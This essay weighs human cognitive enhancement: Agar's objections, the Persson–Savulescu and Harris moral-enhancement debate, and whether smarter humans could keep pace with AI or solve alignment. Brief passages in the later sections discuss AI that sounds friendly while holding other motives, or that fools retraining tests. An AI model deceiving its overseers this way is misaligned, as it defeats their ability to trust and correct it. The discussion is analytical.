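The philosopher Nicholas Agar supports moderate enhancement, which keeps people within or close to the current limits of human ability, and opposes radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond those limits. A gain of 15 IQ points would be moderate for nearly everyone, while Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations above average would be radical. Agar doesn't think posthumans, his term for radically enhanced people, would be worse than humans. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) says there is nothing objectively inferior about being a chimpanzee either, but that becoming one would be a mistake for him, given what he values.

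Agar worries that radical enhancement would estrange people from what they now love. Jane Austen's novels matter to readers because they are about human beings, and a vastly more intelligent reader might find them as dull as an adult finds a picture book. A woman who became far more intelligent than her husband might come to treat him like a child. Agar suspects that if both were enhanced, their interests would drift apart. Davies recounts Agar's comparison with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with contented, emotionless copies. The copies are glad of the change, but Agar thinks a human would still be wrong to want it.

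Some of these predictions look too gloomy. A music lover might grow tired of Bach, as Davies says, but she would probably turn to more complex music, and her husband could share her new taste if he had changed too. Very intelligent people also enjoy food, sport, sex and travel, so a couple of unequal intelligence could still have plenty in common. Some people don't much like who they are and would welcome the change.

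The main reply to Agar is that growing up has the same drawbacks. Adults lose touch with much of what they loved as children, yet hardly anyone would want a child to take a pill that kept him seven years old forever. Becoming posthuman might also be worth such losses. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord use the comparison with growing up to argue that people who oppose enhancement are often just biased in favour of the way things are.

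Agar answers that most children want to grow up, and that adults have the rational capacities to make lasting decisions about their lives. People who enhanced themselves repeatedly would never reach that stage, because each version would look childish to the next. Davies compares this to walking along an endless beach that gets slightly better the further you go. Someone who never sits down won't enjoy the beach, but most people could pick a good enough spot and stop there. The stopping point would be arbitrary, but it needn't be the unenhanced state they started from.

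Others suggest that radical enhancement would be harmless if it came gradually. Agar points out that people want to avoid dementia even when it develops slowly. But dementia is bad because people lose abilities, so the comparison can't show that gaining abilities slowly is bad. Davies has a better example, in which a young couple go into politics and over many years drift into a marriage they keep up for the voters. Neither regrets it by the end, but if they could have foreseen it at the start, they would have had good reason to resist.

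Agar's argument should make a happy adult hesitate before a very large change. It is much weaker against genetic selection, because a child who was always highly able has no earlier attachments to lose. Agar accepts this but adds that parents may reasonably prefer children they can relate to. He would still support having posthuman children if that were the only way to avoid the apocalypse.

### Power without judgement

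In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where Benson-Tilsen collects objections to his own programme, he imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The change wouldn't do much harm if the child also gained an adult's self-control, but without it, the next tantrum could kill someone. He worries that a programme to raise IQ, which is much easier to measure than wisdom, would similarly make people more capable without making them wiser, at a time when careless use of technology can already be catastrophic. Benson-Tilsen doesn't fully believe every objection on his list, but says that some of them give him real pause.

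The example exaggerates the problem. A three-year-old has almost no self-control, while an enhanced adult would start with the usual amount. Greater intelligence, unlike greater strength, may also help people foresee the results of their actions. The enhanced adult is more like an ordinary driver who moves from a small car to a lorry. He is no more reckless than before, but his mistakes can do more damage.

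The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a fuller argument in 2008. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes its five steps in order to attack them. In brief, they are:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, makes it easier for small groups or single people to harm millions.
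3. In a large population some people will want to do this, unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Nobody can bring about such a large moral improvement now, or is likely to soon.
5. So progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the danger, until someone finds an effective way to make people more moral.

Harris calls the first step absurd, citing vaccines, which have saved many millions of lives, and Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 tackled a man trying to blow up an airliner carrying 290 people. Persson and Savulescu (2011) reply in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, while few will ever get the chance to save as many. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign that had to reach every country, but releasing the virus in the world's major airports would be far quicker.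 They are right that people have more opportunities to kill many others than to save as many. They also point out that one nuclear war might end worthwhile life on Earth for ever, while no single act could guarantee that it continues.

To illustrate the second and third steps, suppose each person who has the means to cause a catastrophe has a one in a million chance of doing so in any given year. If 1,000 people have the means, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent. If a million people have them, it is 63 per cent, even though each person's chance of causing a catastrophe is the same. Making all million people ten times less likely to try would reduce the risk to about 10 per cent, but so would a defence that stopped nine out of ten attempts. The argument therefore can't show that cognitive enhancement would make the world more dangerous overall, because that depends on whether more intelligent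 people would spread dangerous technology faster than they found ways to defend against it.

Harris thinks cognitive enhancement would also improve defences. Better scientists could develop vaccines sooner, and cleverer people might cause fewer disasters through incompetence, which moral enhancement would do little to prevent. He also accuses Persson and Savulescu of wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold, which would lead to deaths. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that such a policy would threaten the development of moral enhancement too. Persson and Savulescu deny that they want a delay and say society should pursue both kinds of enhancement at once. Harris's reading was partly understandable, because they wrote in their original paper that removing the risk would require moral enhancement for everyone.

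### Does judgement improve with intelligence?

Cognitive enhancement could create an imbalance if it raised IQ without a matching rise in patience and good judgement. Shamosh and Gray (2008) pooled 24 studies of delay discounting, the tendency to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. More intelligent people were more willing to wait, but the correlation was only about 0.23. Even if the correlation existed entirely because intelligence makes people patient, a gain of 30 IQ points would take an average person to the 98th percentile for intelligence but only to about the 68th for patience.

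The evidence on cooperation is more encouraging. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating in any one round, but both do better if they keep cooperating. Jones (2008) compared experiments at different American universities and found that students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for each extra 100 points on their university's average SAT score. Universities differ in many other ways, but Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) found a similar pattern when they grouped players by their own intelligence scores. Cooperation rose over time to nearly 100 per cent in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others.

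The difference appeared in games where a short-term gain conflicted with a long-term one, so the more intelligent players may have had more foresight rather than more kindness. Foresight is enough to make a businesswoman keep her promises to a regular customer, but it would not stop someone who wanted to release a virus, and it might help him plan the release.

Intelligence seems to offer little protection against the bias blind spot, people's belief that they are less biased than others. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that more able participants had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot. This gives a little support to the philosopher Mark Walker, who worries in Gizmodo's *Is human super-intelligence a bad idea?* that people with narrowly enhanced intelligence could become pig-headed and far too sure of themselves. He would want to enhance modesty and self-reflection as well.

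All of these studies compared people who already differed in intelligence, and none tested what happens when someone's intelligence rises. The links could be weaker or stronger after an enhancement. Having time to learn judgement may also help. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay suggested that wisdom is easier to teach than intelligence, though harder to raise with drugs or genes. The three-year-old gets his strength overnight, but a child born from a selected embryo would have about twenty years to learn judgement before she might run a laboratory.

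### Better reasoning as a moral aid

Harris's deeper objection is that Persson and Savulescu separate thinking from morality too sharply. He argues that racism depends largely on false beliefs and careless generalisations, which education and clear thinking can correct. Racism has declined a great deal over the past century without any biological treatment. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* goes further and argues that thinking well requires certain moral goods, so nobody could fully enhance cognition without also aiming at those goods. This is plausible for a historian, who needs honesty to weigh evidence she dislikes, but less so for a poisoner, who only needs to know chemistry.

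Persson and Savulescu agree that better reasoning can reduce racism, but say that knowing what is right isn't enough. Harris himself says that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. Hormone treatment can reduce a paedophile's sex drive and make him less likely to offend, and no improvement in his reasoning would work as well. Persson and Savulescu have the better argument here, since someone who already knows he is doing wrong doesn't need better reasoning to see it. Harris's reply works best for harm caused by ignorance or muddled thinking, which may well be most harm.

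Harris also fears that moral enhancement would take away people's freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu answer that someone who reliably does right for good reasons is no less free than someone who sometimes fails. Later the dispute turned to what would count as moral enhancement. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, discusses the difference between making people more moral and only making them more motivated to be moral. A zealot is highly motivated and may do more harm because of it. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, say that effective moral enhancement requires moral reasoning, which brings the two sides closer together.

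Moral enhancement could also create an imbalance. *Is moral bioenhancement dangerous?* describes Agar's argument that normal moral judgement depends on a balance between several capacities, so strengthening only some of them would lead to mistakes. For example, a judge with greatly increased empathy might feel so sorry for the defendant that she forgot about his victims. But the article argues that being strong in one moral capacity need not make a person's judgement worse. That seems right for small changes, because many unusually empathetic people have good judgement. There is no evidence either way for very large changes.

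## Enhancement as a response to advanced AI

Some of the people most worried about AI want to make humans smarter, for two different reasons. One hope is that enhanced people could keep pace with AI systems, so that humans go on running the economy and making the important decisions. The other is that much smarter people could solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend, while governments hold back AI development. Keeping pace would require people to improve as fast as AI does, whereas solving alignment would only require some people to become able enough to finish one very hard piece of research in time.

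### Keeping pace with AI

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect that an AI far more intelligent than people, built with today's methods, would kill everyone. They favour human enhancement but don't think it could keep up with unrestrained AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses. A half-mechanical horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but anyone trying to build one in 1908, when the Model T went on sale, would have lost to the car even with a twenty-year head start.

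AI improves much faster than people can through genetic enhancement. An AI company can release a better model every few months and run thousands of copies at once, while a genetic change to an embryo takes about twenty years to produce a working adult.

Brain implants would avoid that wait. Companies such as Neuralink are developing them, and *Biological superintelligence*, a forum post, says that they could hypothetically make people more intelligent. So far they have mainly helped paralysed people type and move a cursor. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported an implant for a woman who could no longer speak clearly because of motor neurone disease. It turned her attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Restoring communication in this way is wonderful, but it is not evidence that an implant can make a healthy person think better.

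Yudkowsky and Soares point out that healthy people can already get information into their brains quickly by reading it off a screen. To beat reading, an implant would have to add knowledge in whatever form the brain stores it, and nobody knows what that form is. If scientists began to work it out, AI researchers might use the discovery first. An AI could also do anything a person with an implant could, perhaps ten thousand times faster.

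The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, describes intelligence enhancement as a way for humans "to keep pace with AI". That could work only if AI progress slowed a great deal, and the slowdown would then be the main reason humans kept pace.

### The argument for smarter alignment researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful about alignment. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they call enhancement the most promising of several strategies for the period after a shutdown of AI development, though they are very unsure it would succeed. Their argument depends on five premises.

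1. Today's researchers are unlikely to solve alignment in time.
2. Much abler people could solve it.
3. Scientists can produce such people without seriously distorting their minds.
4. There is enough time to do this.
5. The new people would help safety more than they speed up dangerous AI.

If each of the five premises had a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, there would be about a 17 per cent chance that all five were true. That is too low to rely on the plan, but it might justify some research if the alternative really is extinction.

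### Could abler people solve alignment?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when people today think they have solved alignment, this is only weak evidence that they have, though they don't think the problem is impossible. Alchemists who thought they could turn lead into gold were in the same position. Scientists usually correct such mistakes by trying things and failing, but the first serious failure with a superintelligent AI might leave no chance to try again.

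Suppose that 1 in 100 proposed solutions is right, and that researchers accept 90 per cent of the right ones and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Only 8 per cent of the solutions they accept will be right. If they accepted just 0.1 per cent of the wrong ones, 90 per cent would be right. So the plan needs people who very rarely fool themselves, as well as people with better ideas.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and correct for it. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, which shows how far a great mind can get without trial and error. But he also spent about thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Research on the bias blind spot also suggests that more intelligent people are no better at seeing their own biases.

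Some people dispute that today's researchers will fail. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that AI systems are unusually easy to study because their makers can inspect, copy and retrain them. Many researchers also hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment work. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would also be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could reliably check its answer. Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on alignment, much of it at MIRI, now thinks that putting more resources into it barely helps.

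The more people doubt that today's researchers can solve AI alignment, the harder they must think the problem is, and the less certain it is that anyone could solve it. Benson-Tilsen compares solving alignment in 15 years to the ancient Greeks reaching the moon in 15 years. This comparison partly undermines his case, because a few thousand extra geniuses wouldn't have got the Greeks to the moon in that time when they also lacked rocket fuel, suitable metals and two thousand years of physics.

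### Which methods could produce such people?

The drug trials are strong evidence against using stimulants or similar drugs in existing adults for strong intelligence amplification. That would require a gain of 30 to 50 IQ points, and the trials are consistent with a general gain of about 4 at most. The inverted U is also a reason to doubt that raising dopamine further would work better. But the trials provide very little evidence about genetic methods, which would change how a brain grows rather than adjust the chemistry of a developed one.

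Other adult methods, such as implants or editing genes in the brain, remain possible. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), Benson-Tilsen argues that they would probably be no faster than reprogenetics, his word for methods that let parents influence the genes of their future children.

Benson-Tilsen's best argument is that genetic research can draw on billions of people who are already alive, because researchers can compare their genes with their intelligence. Someone testing a new treatment for adult brains would have to try it on a volunteer and wait perhaps a year for one result, which might be distorted by practice at the tests. Animal experiments help little, because better memory in a chimpanzee may not mean better reasoning in a person. Adult brains have also lost many connections and much of their flexibility, and the processes that correct small errors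 in a growing brain have largely stopped. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but without one he expects adult methods to take decades.

He is too confident about genetics, though, when he says it probably needs no full test in people because natural variation has already provided the evidence. That evidence comes from genomes within the ordinary range, and his target of seven standard deviations above average is far outside it. Yudkowsky and Soares ask only for slow and modest enhancement, but going beyond Einstein's level would be a modest step only for someone who started at a very high level.

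### The timetable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can match or beat people at nearly all mental work. Benson-Tilsen says that if AGI arrives within 15 years, genetic enhancement will be "almost totally useless" against the danger it poses.

In the discussion below *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic amplification technically possible in 5 to 10 years. The method would use eggs and sperm grown from other cells, together with repeated selection or editing. He allows 15 to 20 years for the children to grow up, noting that von Neumann began making important contributions to mathematics at about 20. If the money arrived in 2026, the first of these children would be grown up between about 2046 and 2056.

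| Estimate | Development | Growing up | First adults ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen | 5 to 10 years | 15 to 20 years | 2046 to 2056 |
| Millidge | 15 to 30 years | at least 20 years | 2060 to 2075 |
| A reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay | about 50 years in all | included | about 2076 |

Millidge expects a longer wait partly because he has a much larger programme in mind. At a very rough cost of $100,000 each, $1 trillion a year would pay for 10 million enhanced people, about as many as are born in China annually. That would require artificial wombs, and as far as he knows nobody has yet kept any animal embryo alive in one from fertilisation to birth. A programme to produce a few thousand researchers could rely on ordinary pregnancies.

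The reader's estimate, which he calls a wild guess, is longer for a different reason. He expects that one generation of slightly altered children would have to grow up healthy before anyone could try larger changes. A cautious regulator might well insist on this, and the leg and heart problems of modern meat chickens suggest that the caution would be reasonable.

Enhanced researchers could begin the work in 2046, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a large group of them would still need years or decades to solve alignment.

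Forecasts differ on whether there is that much time. Millidge says that ten years now counts as a long forecast in AI. The reader who made the wild guess expects AGI in 5 to 20 years, and superintelligent AI 1 to 10 years after that. Counting from 2026, superintelligence would arrive between about 2032 and 2056. Even on Benson-Tilsen's timetable, the first enhanced adults would come before superintelligence only if it arrived late in that range.

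Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody has good grounds to be more than about 80 per cent confident that AGI will arrive within 15 years. He argues that current AI systems get most of their skill from the vast amount of human work they were trained on, and that they still learn less efficiently than people and struggle to produce good new concepts. He also expects AI to speed up programming much more than the search for new ideas. These gaps look smaller now that AI systems have begun to produce new results in mathematics. They may still be real, but they are a weak reason to count on several more decades before AGI.

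### Does an earlier date still help?

In 2023, Benson-Tilsen argued in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that some people should prepare for worlds in which AGI takes 20 or 50 years. He has since argued that speeding up enhancement helps even if those worlds are unlikely. Suppose enhanced people would make the world safe in 50 years, and extra effort today would shorten that to 40. That effort helps if AGI would have arrived between 40 and 50 years from now.

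The table assumes that the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year. The rows for 5 and 10 per cent are Benson-Tilsen's examples, and the other two use the same calculation.

| Chance of AGI each year | No AGI after 20 years | No AGI after 40 years | No AGI after 50 years | Gain from reaching safety at year 40 instead of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 67% | 61% | 6.4 points |
| 5% | 36% | 13% | 8% | 5.2 points |
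| 10% | 12% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |

These gains are too large because they assume that enhanced people would certainly succeed. If they had a one in five chance of success, the 5.2 points would fall to about 1. But assuming a fixed yearly chance of AGI understates the benefit for someone who is unsure what that chance is. If she is 80 per cent confident that it is 20 per cent a year, and otherwise thinks it is 1 per cent, her expected gain is about 1.3 points, nearly all of it from the possibility that it is 1 per cent. The argument therefore fails only for someone who is extremely confident that AGI is close.

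Halting AI development would have a similar effect to lowering the yearly chance. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that the halt must come first, since even people much smarter than Einstein probably couldn't solve alignment during an arms race. They say enhancement is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. Benson-Tilsen agrees that a pause is a top priority, but asks what humanity would do with it, since a pause without progress on a lasting solution would only delay the danger.

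Neither side can assume a long and effective halt. No government has imposed one, and Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Delay also leaves more time for other disasters. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delay reduces the total risk to humanity's survival only if the risk from AI is high compared with other risks. If the risk from other catastrophes is 0.1 per cent a year, a 30-year delay adds about 3 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that.

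### Would smarter people make AI safer?

More intelligent people could also build dangerous AI sooner. Benson-Tilsen takes this seriously enough to have written an essay on each side.

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument for enhancement, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, applies the reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised. Under this test, people who think that increasing something would be bad must consider whether reducing it would be good. If they think it wouldn't, they must believe that the present amount is about right, and should be able to explain why. Benson-Tilsen argues that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger from AI, and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest possible, so raising it would probably help.

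The first step is open to doubt, because dangerous AI would probably take longer to arrive if the world's leading AI researchers were less intelligent, and someone who thinks AI is by far the greatest danger might welcome that. Benson-Tilsen's opposing essay gives another answer, that institutions have adapted to people as they are now, so a rapid change could weaken the ones that regulate technology. The test is a good way to make opponents explain their position, but they can do so here with either of these arguments.

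He also argues that good outcomes take more ideas to achieve than bad outcomes do. Anyone with a knife can injure a patient, but a surgeon has to know exactly where to cut and what to do afterwards. Similarly, it should take less understanding to build an AI that causes havoc than a safe one, so extra intelligence should help safety more. A safe AI probably does take more understanding to build, but it doesn't follow that extra intelligence would speed up safety research more. If AI developers need ten more good ideas and alignment researchers need a thousand, cleverer people could still come up with the developers' ten first.

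Enhancement might also weaken the motives for building AGI. If millions of brilliant people were curing cancer and ageing, there would be less reason to gamble on AGI to do it, although Benson-Tilsen now suspects this effect would be fairly small. Very intelligent AI researchers might also see more clearly that their work was dangerous, and stop. But he admits that clever people can deceive themselves too. Many highly able people have heard the warnings and still work on AI, which suggests that seeing the danger depends on more than intelligence.

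On the other side, *HIA and X-risk part 2* observes that intelligence speeds up some kinds of work more than others. Suppose that having new ideas takes up 80 per cent of the time in one field and 20 per cent in another, and that smarter people have ideas five times as fast. Work in the first field will go 2.8 times as fast, and work in the second only 1.2 times as fast. The search for fundamentally new ways to build AI resembles the first field. Regulating AI is more like the second, since it depends on explaining the danger, negotiating with other countries and waiting for politicians to decide. A ban on huge data centres also does little to stop someone looking for new ideas on an ordinary computer.

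Alignment also needs ideas, but it may benefit less from extra people than AI development does. An AI developer can try something, see whether it works and combine it with other people's improvements. Alignment researchers have less to experiment on, because many of the problems may not appear until AGI exists. Progress often means learning why a whole class of solutions can't work, and newcomers have to understand those obstacles before they can contribute much. This makes the work hard to divide among thousands of people. It also requires patience, humility and good judgement, which may not rise as much as IQ.

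If this is right, alignment would benefit mainly from a small number of extraordinary people, while AI development would also benefit from a large number of fairly clever ones. This complicates the plan, because choosing between embryos, the method closest to working, would produce children slightly cleverer than they would otherwise have been, and so might help AI development more than alignment.

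Suppose that at today's speed dangerous AI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 40 years away. If smarter people doubled the speed of both, they would be 10 and 20 years away, and dangerous AI would still arrive first. For alignment to be solved in time, enhancement would have to multiply the speed of alignment research by more than twice as much as it multiplied the speed of AI development. A ban that slowed AI development to a third of its present speed would put dangerous AI 60 years away, so today's researchers could solve alignment 20 years before it arrived, without enhancement. But if alignment is 200 years away at today's speed, no realistic ban would be enough by itself, and enhancement has the most to offer in that case.

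Society might also be bad at regulating people with very unusual minds. Benson-Tilsen worries that ordinary people would find it harder to teach them good values, give them suitable company, or notice when they were lying or mistaken. Having always been cleverer than those around them, they might trust their own judgement too much. The first families to use a controversial technology might be unusually willing to break rules and push their children towards ambitious technical projects. If the children formed a close community, they could all make the same mistake about AI.

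There is little sign of this among the ablest people alive today. Americans who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 as children mostly went on to conventional success. But nobody has observed people seven standard deviations above average, and an early group of them would face far more attention and pressure than ordinary gifted children do.

### The millions who are already intelligent

One of Benson-Tilsen's readers objected that millions of people already have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. The reader named the mathematician Terence Tao as one who isn't, and argued that such people might not have heard of the risk ten years ago but no longer have that excuse. The reader concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic good sense, so raising it could create new problems faster than it solved them.

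He first estimated that 11 million people have an IQ above 145, assuming that IQ has the same average and spread worldwide as in rich countries. After others objected, he reduced the estimate to between 6 and 8 million. Benson-Tilsen roughly estimates that 3,000 people work on AI safety. Even if all of them had an IQ above 145, they would make up no more than 1 in 2,000 of the people with IQs that high. If enhanced people entered the field at the same rate, a programme that produced 10,000 of them would add about five people to it.

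That is probably too pessimistic. Many of the 6 to 8 million are children, are retired, or have no realistic chance of a research career. Enhanced children might also hear about AI risk from an early age, especially if their parents chose enhancement partly because of it. And the plan needs only a few people, if they are good enough. Benson-Tilsen hopes that, with enough enhanced children, some will also happen to have the wisdom and persistence. He called the objection a good question and said he was still thinking it through, but he expected to conclude that enhancement, good parenting and a healthy public debate were all valuable.

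The objection does show that the plan can't rely on intelligence alone to lead people to work on AI safety. An enhanced 20-year-old would have many job offers, and AI companies could probably pay her more than anyone else.

### Do enhanced humans start with the right values?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned". An enhanced person would have much the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else, including ordinary concern for other people, while an AI trained to sound friendly might have quite different motives. *Biological superintelligence* goes further and claims that superintelligent humans would avoid the alignment problem entirely if they came before AGI.

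That goes too far. One reader of *Biological superintelligence* replied that the problem would become how to preserve a person's values and character through a change that might be more powerful than any drug. This problem mainly concerns adults, though an enhanced child could still grow up selfish.

Millidge thinks that aligning enhanced humans would be harder than aligning AI. People already have strong drives for power, pleasure and status, and power often makes them worse. An AI company can read some of a model's reasoning, pause the model, restore an earlier version and train it again, none of which is possible with a person. Researchers would have to wait about 20 years to learn how a set of genes affects character. If one in ten enhanced people turned out to be brilliant sociopaths, there would be no decent way to correct the mistake, because executing them, imprisoning them for life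 and brainwashing them are all monstrous.

He also denies that people have special access to human values. He thinks the values worth preserving are mostly cultural, that people pass them on through language, and that AI systems trained on language already understand them well. Values have changed so much over the centuries that our ancestors would find many of ours shocking, and enhanced people might not keep ours either.

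Millidge is right about the tools, but he overstates how much they help. Restoring an earlier version of an AI helps only if someone notices that the current one has gone wrong, and he concedes that a retrained model may simply have learned to fool the test. Like a con man, an AI can also understand human morality well without caring about it.

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a 2026 reply to Millidge, argues that similar beings are likely to have similar values. Parents and teachers have long experience of raising humans and none of raising AI. Enhanced people would need the same air, food and climate as everyone else, so they would have less reason than AI to ruin the environment. They would grow up in many families and countries instead of belonging to one company. Because each generation takes decades, governments would have time to react.

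This argument is strong for small changes and gets weaker as the changes get larger. A person with 15 more IQ points would probably care about much the same things as her parents do. What someone seven standard deviations above average would care about is much less clear. Yudkowsky and Soares accept some of these limits. They would want to start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly, and have well-designed institutions, and they think it reasonable to worry that the enhanced group might seize power.

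The largest difference between enhanced people and AI systems may be that AI systems are copies and people are not. If each enhanced person independently has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, a group of 1,000 will almost certainly include a few dangerous people, about ten on average, but the others will heavily outnumber them. If an AI model has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, there is a 99 per cent chance that all its copies are safe and a 1 per cent chance that all of them are dangerous.

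One reader of the reply thought a few psychopaths would be acceptable, because the other enhanced people could deal with them and because even a psychopath doesn't want an AI to kill him. That is reasonable if only a large group could cause a catastrophe, but if one brilliant person with a virus could do it, ten dangerous people in a thousand is far too many.

### Money and objections in 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced a grant round in 2026 for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It expects to distribute $2 million to $4 million for technical research on enhancement and philosophical research on how people should use it. Applications closed on 8 July, and the fund expects to announce its recommendations by the end of November. Benson-Tilsen will help recommend grants but doesn't have the final say.

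The whole funding round is 0.2 to 2 per cent of what he thinks rapid development would cost. It might pay for useful early work, but the timetable that begins in 2026 and ends between 2046 and 2056 depends on money that nobody has committed.

Benson-Tilsen also asked for support from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. In March 2026 he argued in *New cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that human intelligence amplification deserved much more of the movement's attention, but several readers strongly disagreed.

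One practical objection was that there are cheaper ways to raise intelligence. A reader claimed that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that campaigns against lead paint, can raise IQ for less than $1 per point. Benson-Tilsen answered that this would be fantastic if true, but that the same lead can be removed only once and humanity especially needs more extremely intelligent people.

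The lead campaign is a stronger alternative than that answer suggests. If a million children with an average IQ of 100 each gained 2 points, the number above 145 would rise from about 1,350 to about 2,070. If the claimed price is right, that is about 700 more people at this level for about $2 million, with no new technology and no wait before the first children benefit. Removing lead would suit people who just want more very able scientists, but it would not satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, because it couldn't produce anyone far beyond Einstein.

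Other readers objected on ethical grounds. One said that reopening the discussion of eugenics damages the movement's health work in poorer countries and drives away members of groups that have suffered oppression and genocide in its name. This reader doubted that anyone in the movement could discuss the subject without doing this harm. Benson-Tilsen replied that he opposes eugenic policies, such as paying certain kinds of people to have children or not to have them. He wants to offer parents a free choice, with equal access for every ancestry group.

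Another reader accepted Benson-Tilsen's good intentions but pointed out that he would not control how societies used the technology. If Bulgarians adopted genetic enhancement and Romanians banned it, the Bulgarians might come to see the Romanians as inferior and treat them accordingly. Benson-Tilsen expects no clear line between enhanced and unenhanced people, because their abilities would overlap a great deal. This is a fair description of small gains, but much less so of the very large ones he hopes for. He also wants a liberal democracy to develop the technology first and make it cheap, which he could encourage but not guarantee.

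A third reader worried that parents would become responsible for traits that are now a matter of chance, and that a child whose parents had refused enhancement might resent them. He also worried that authoritarian governments could select for traits that suited them, and that democracies might feel forced to compete. He suggested working on methods for adults too, since adults can choose for themselves. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but he thinks the methods for adults are the least likely to work soon.
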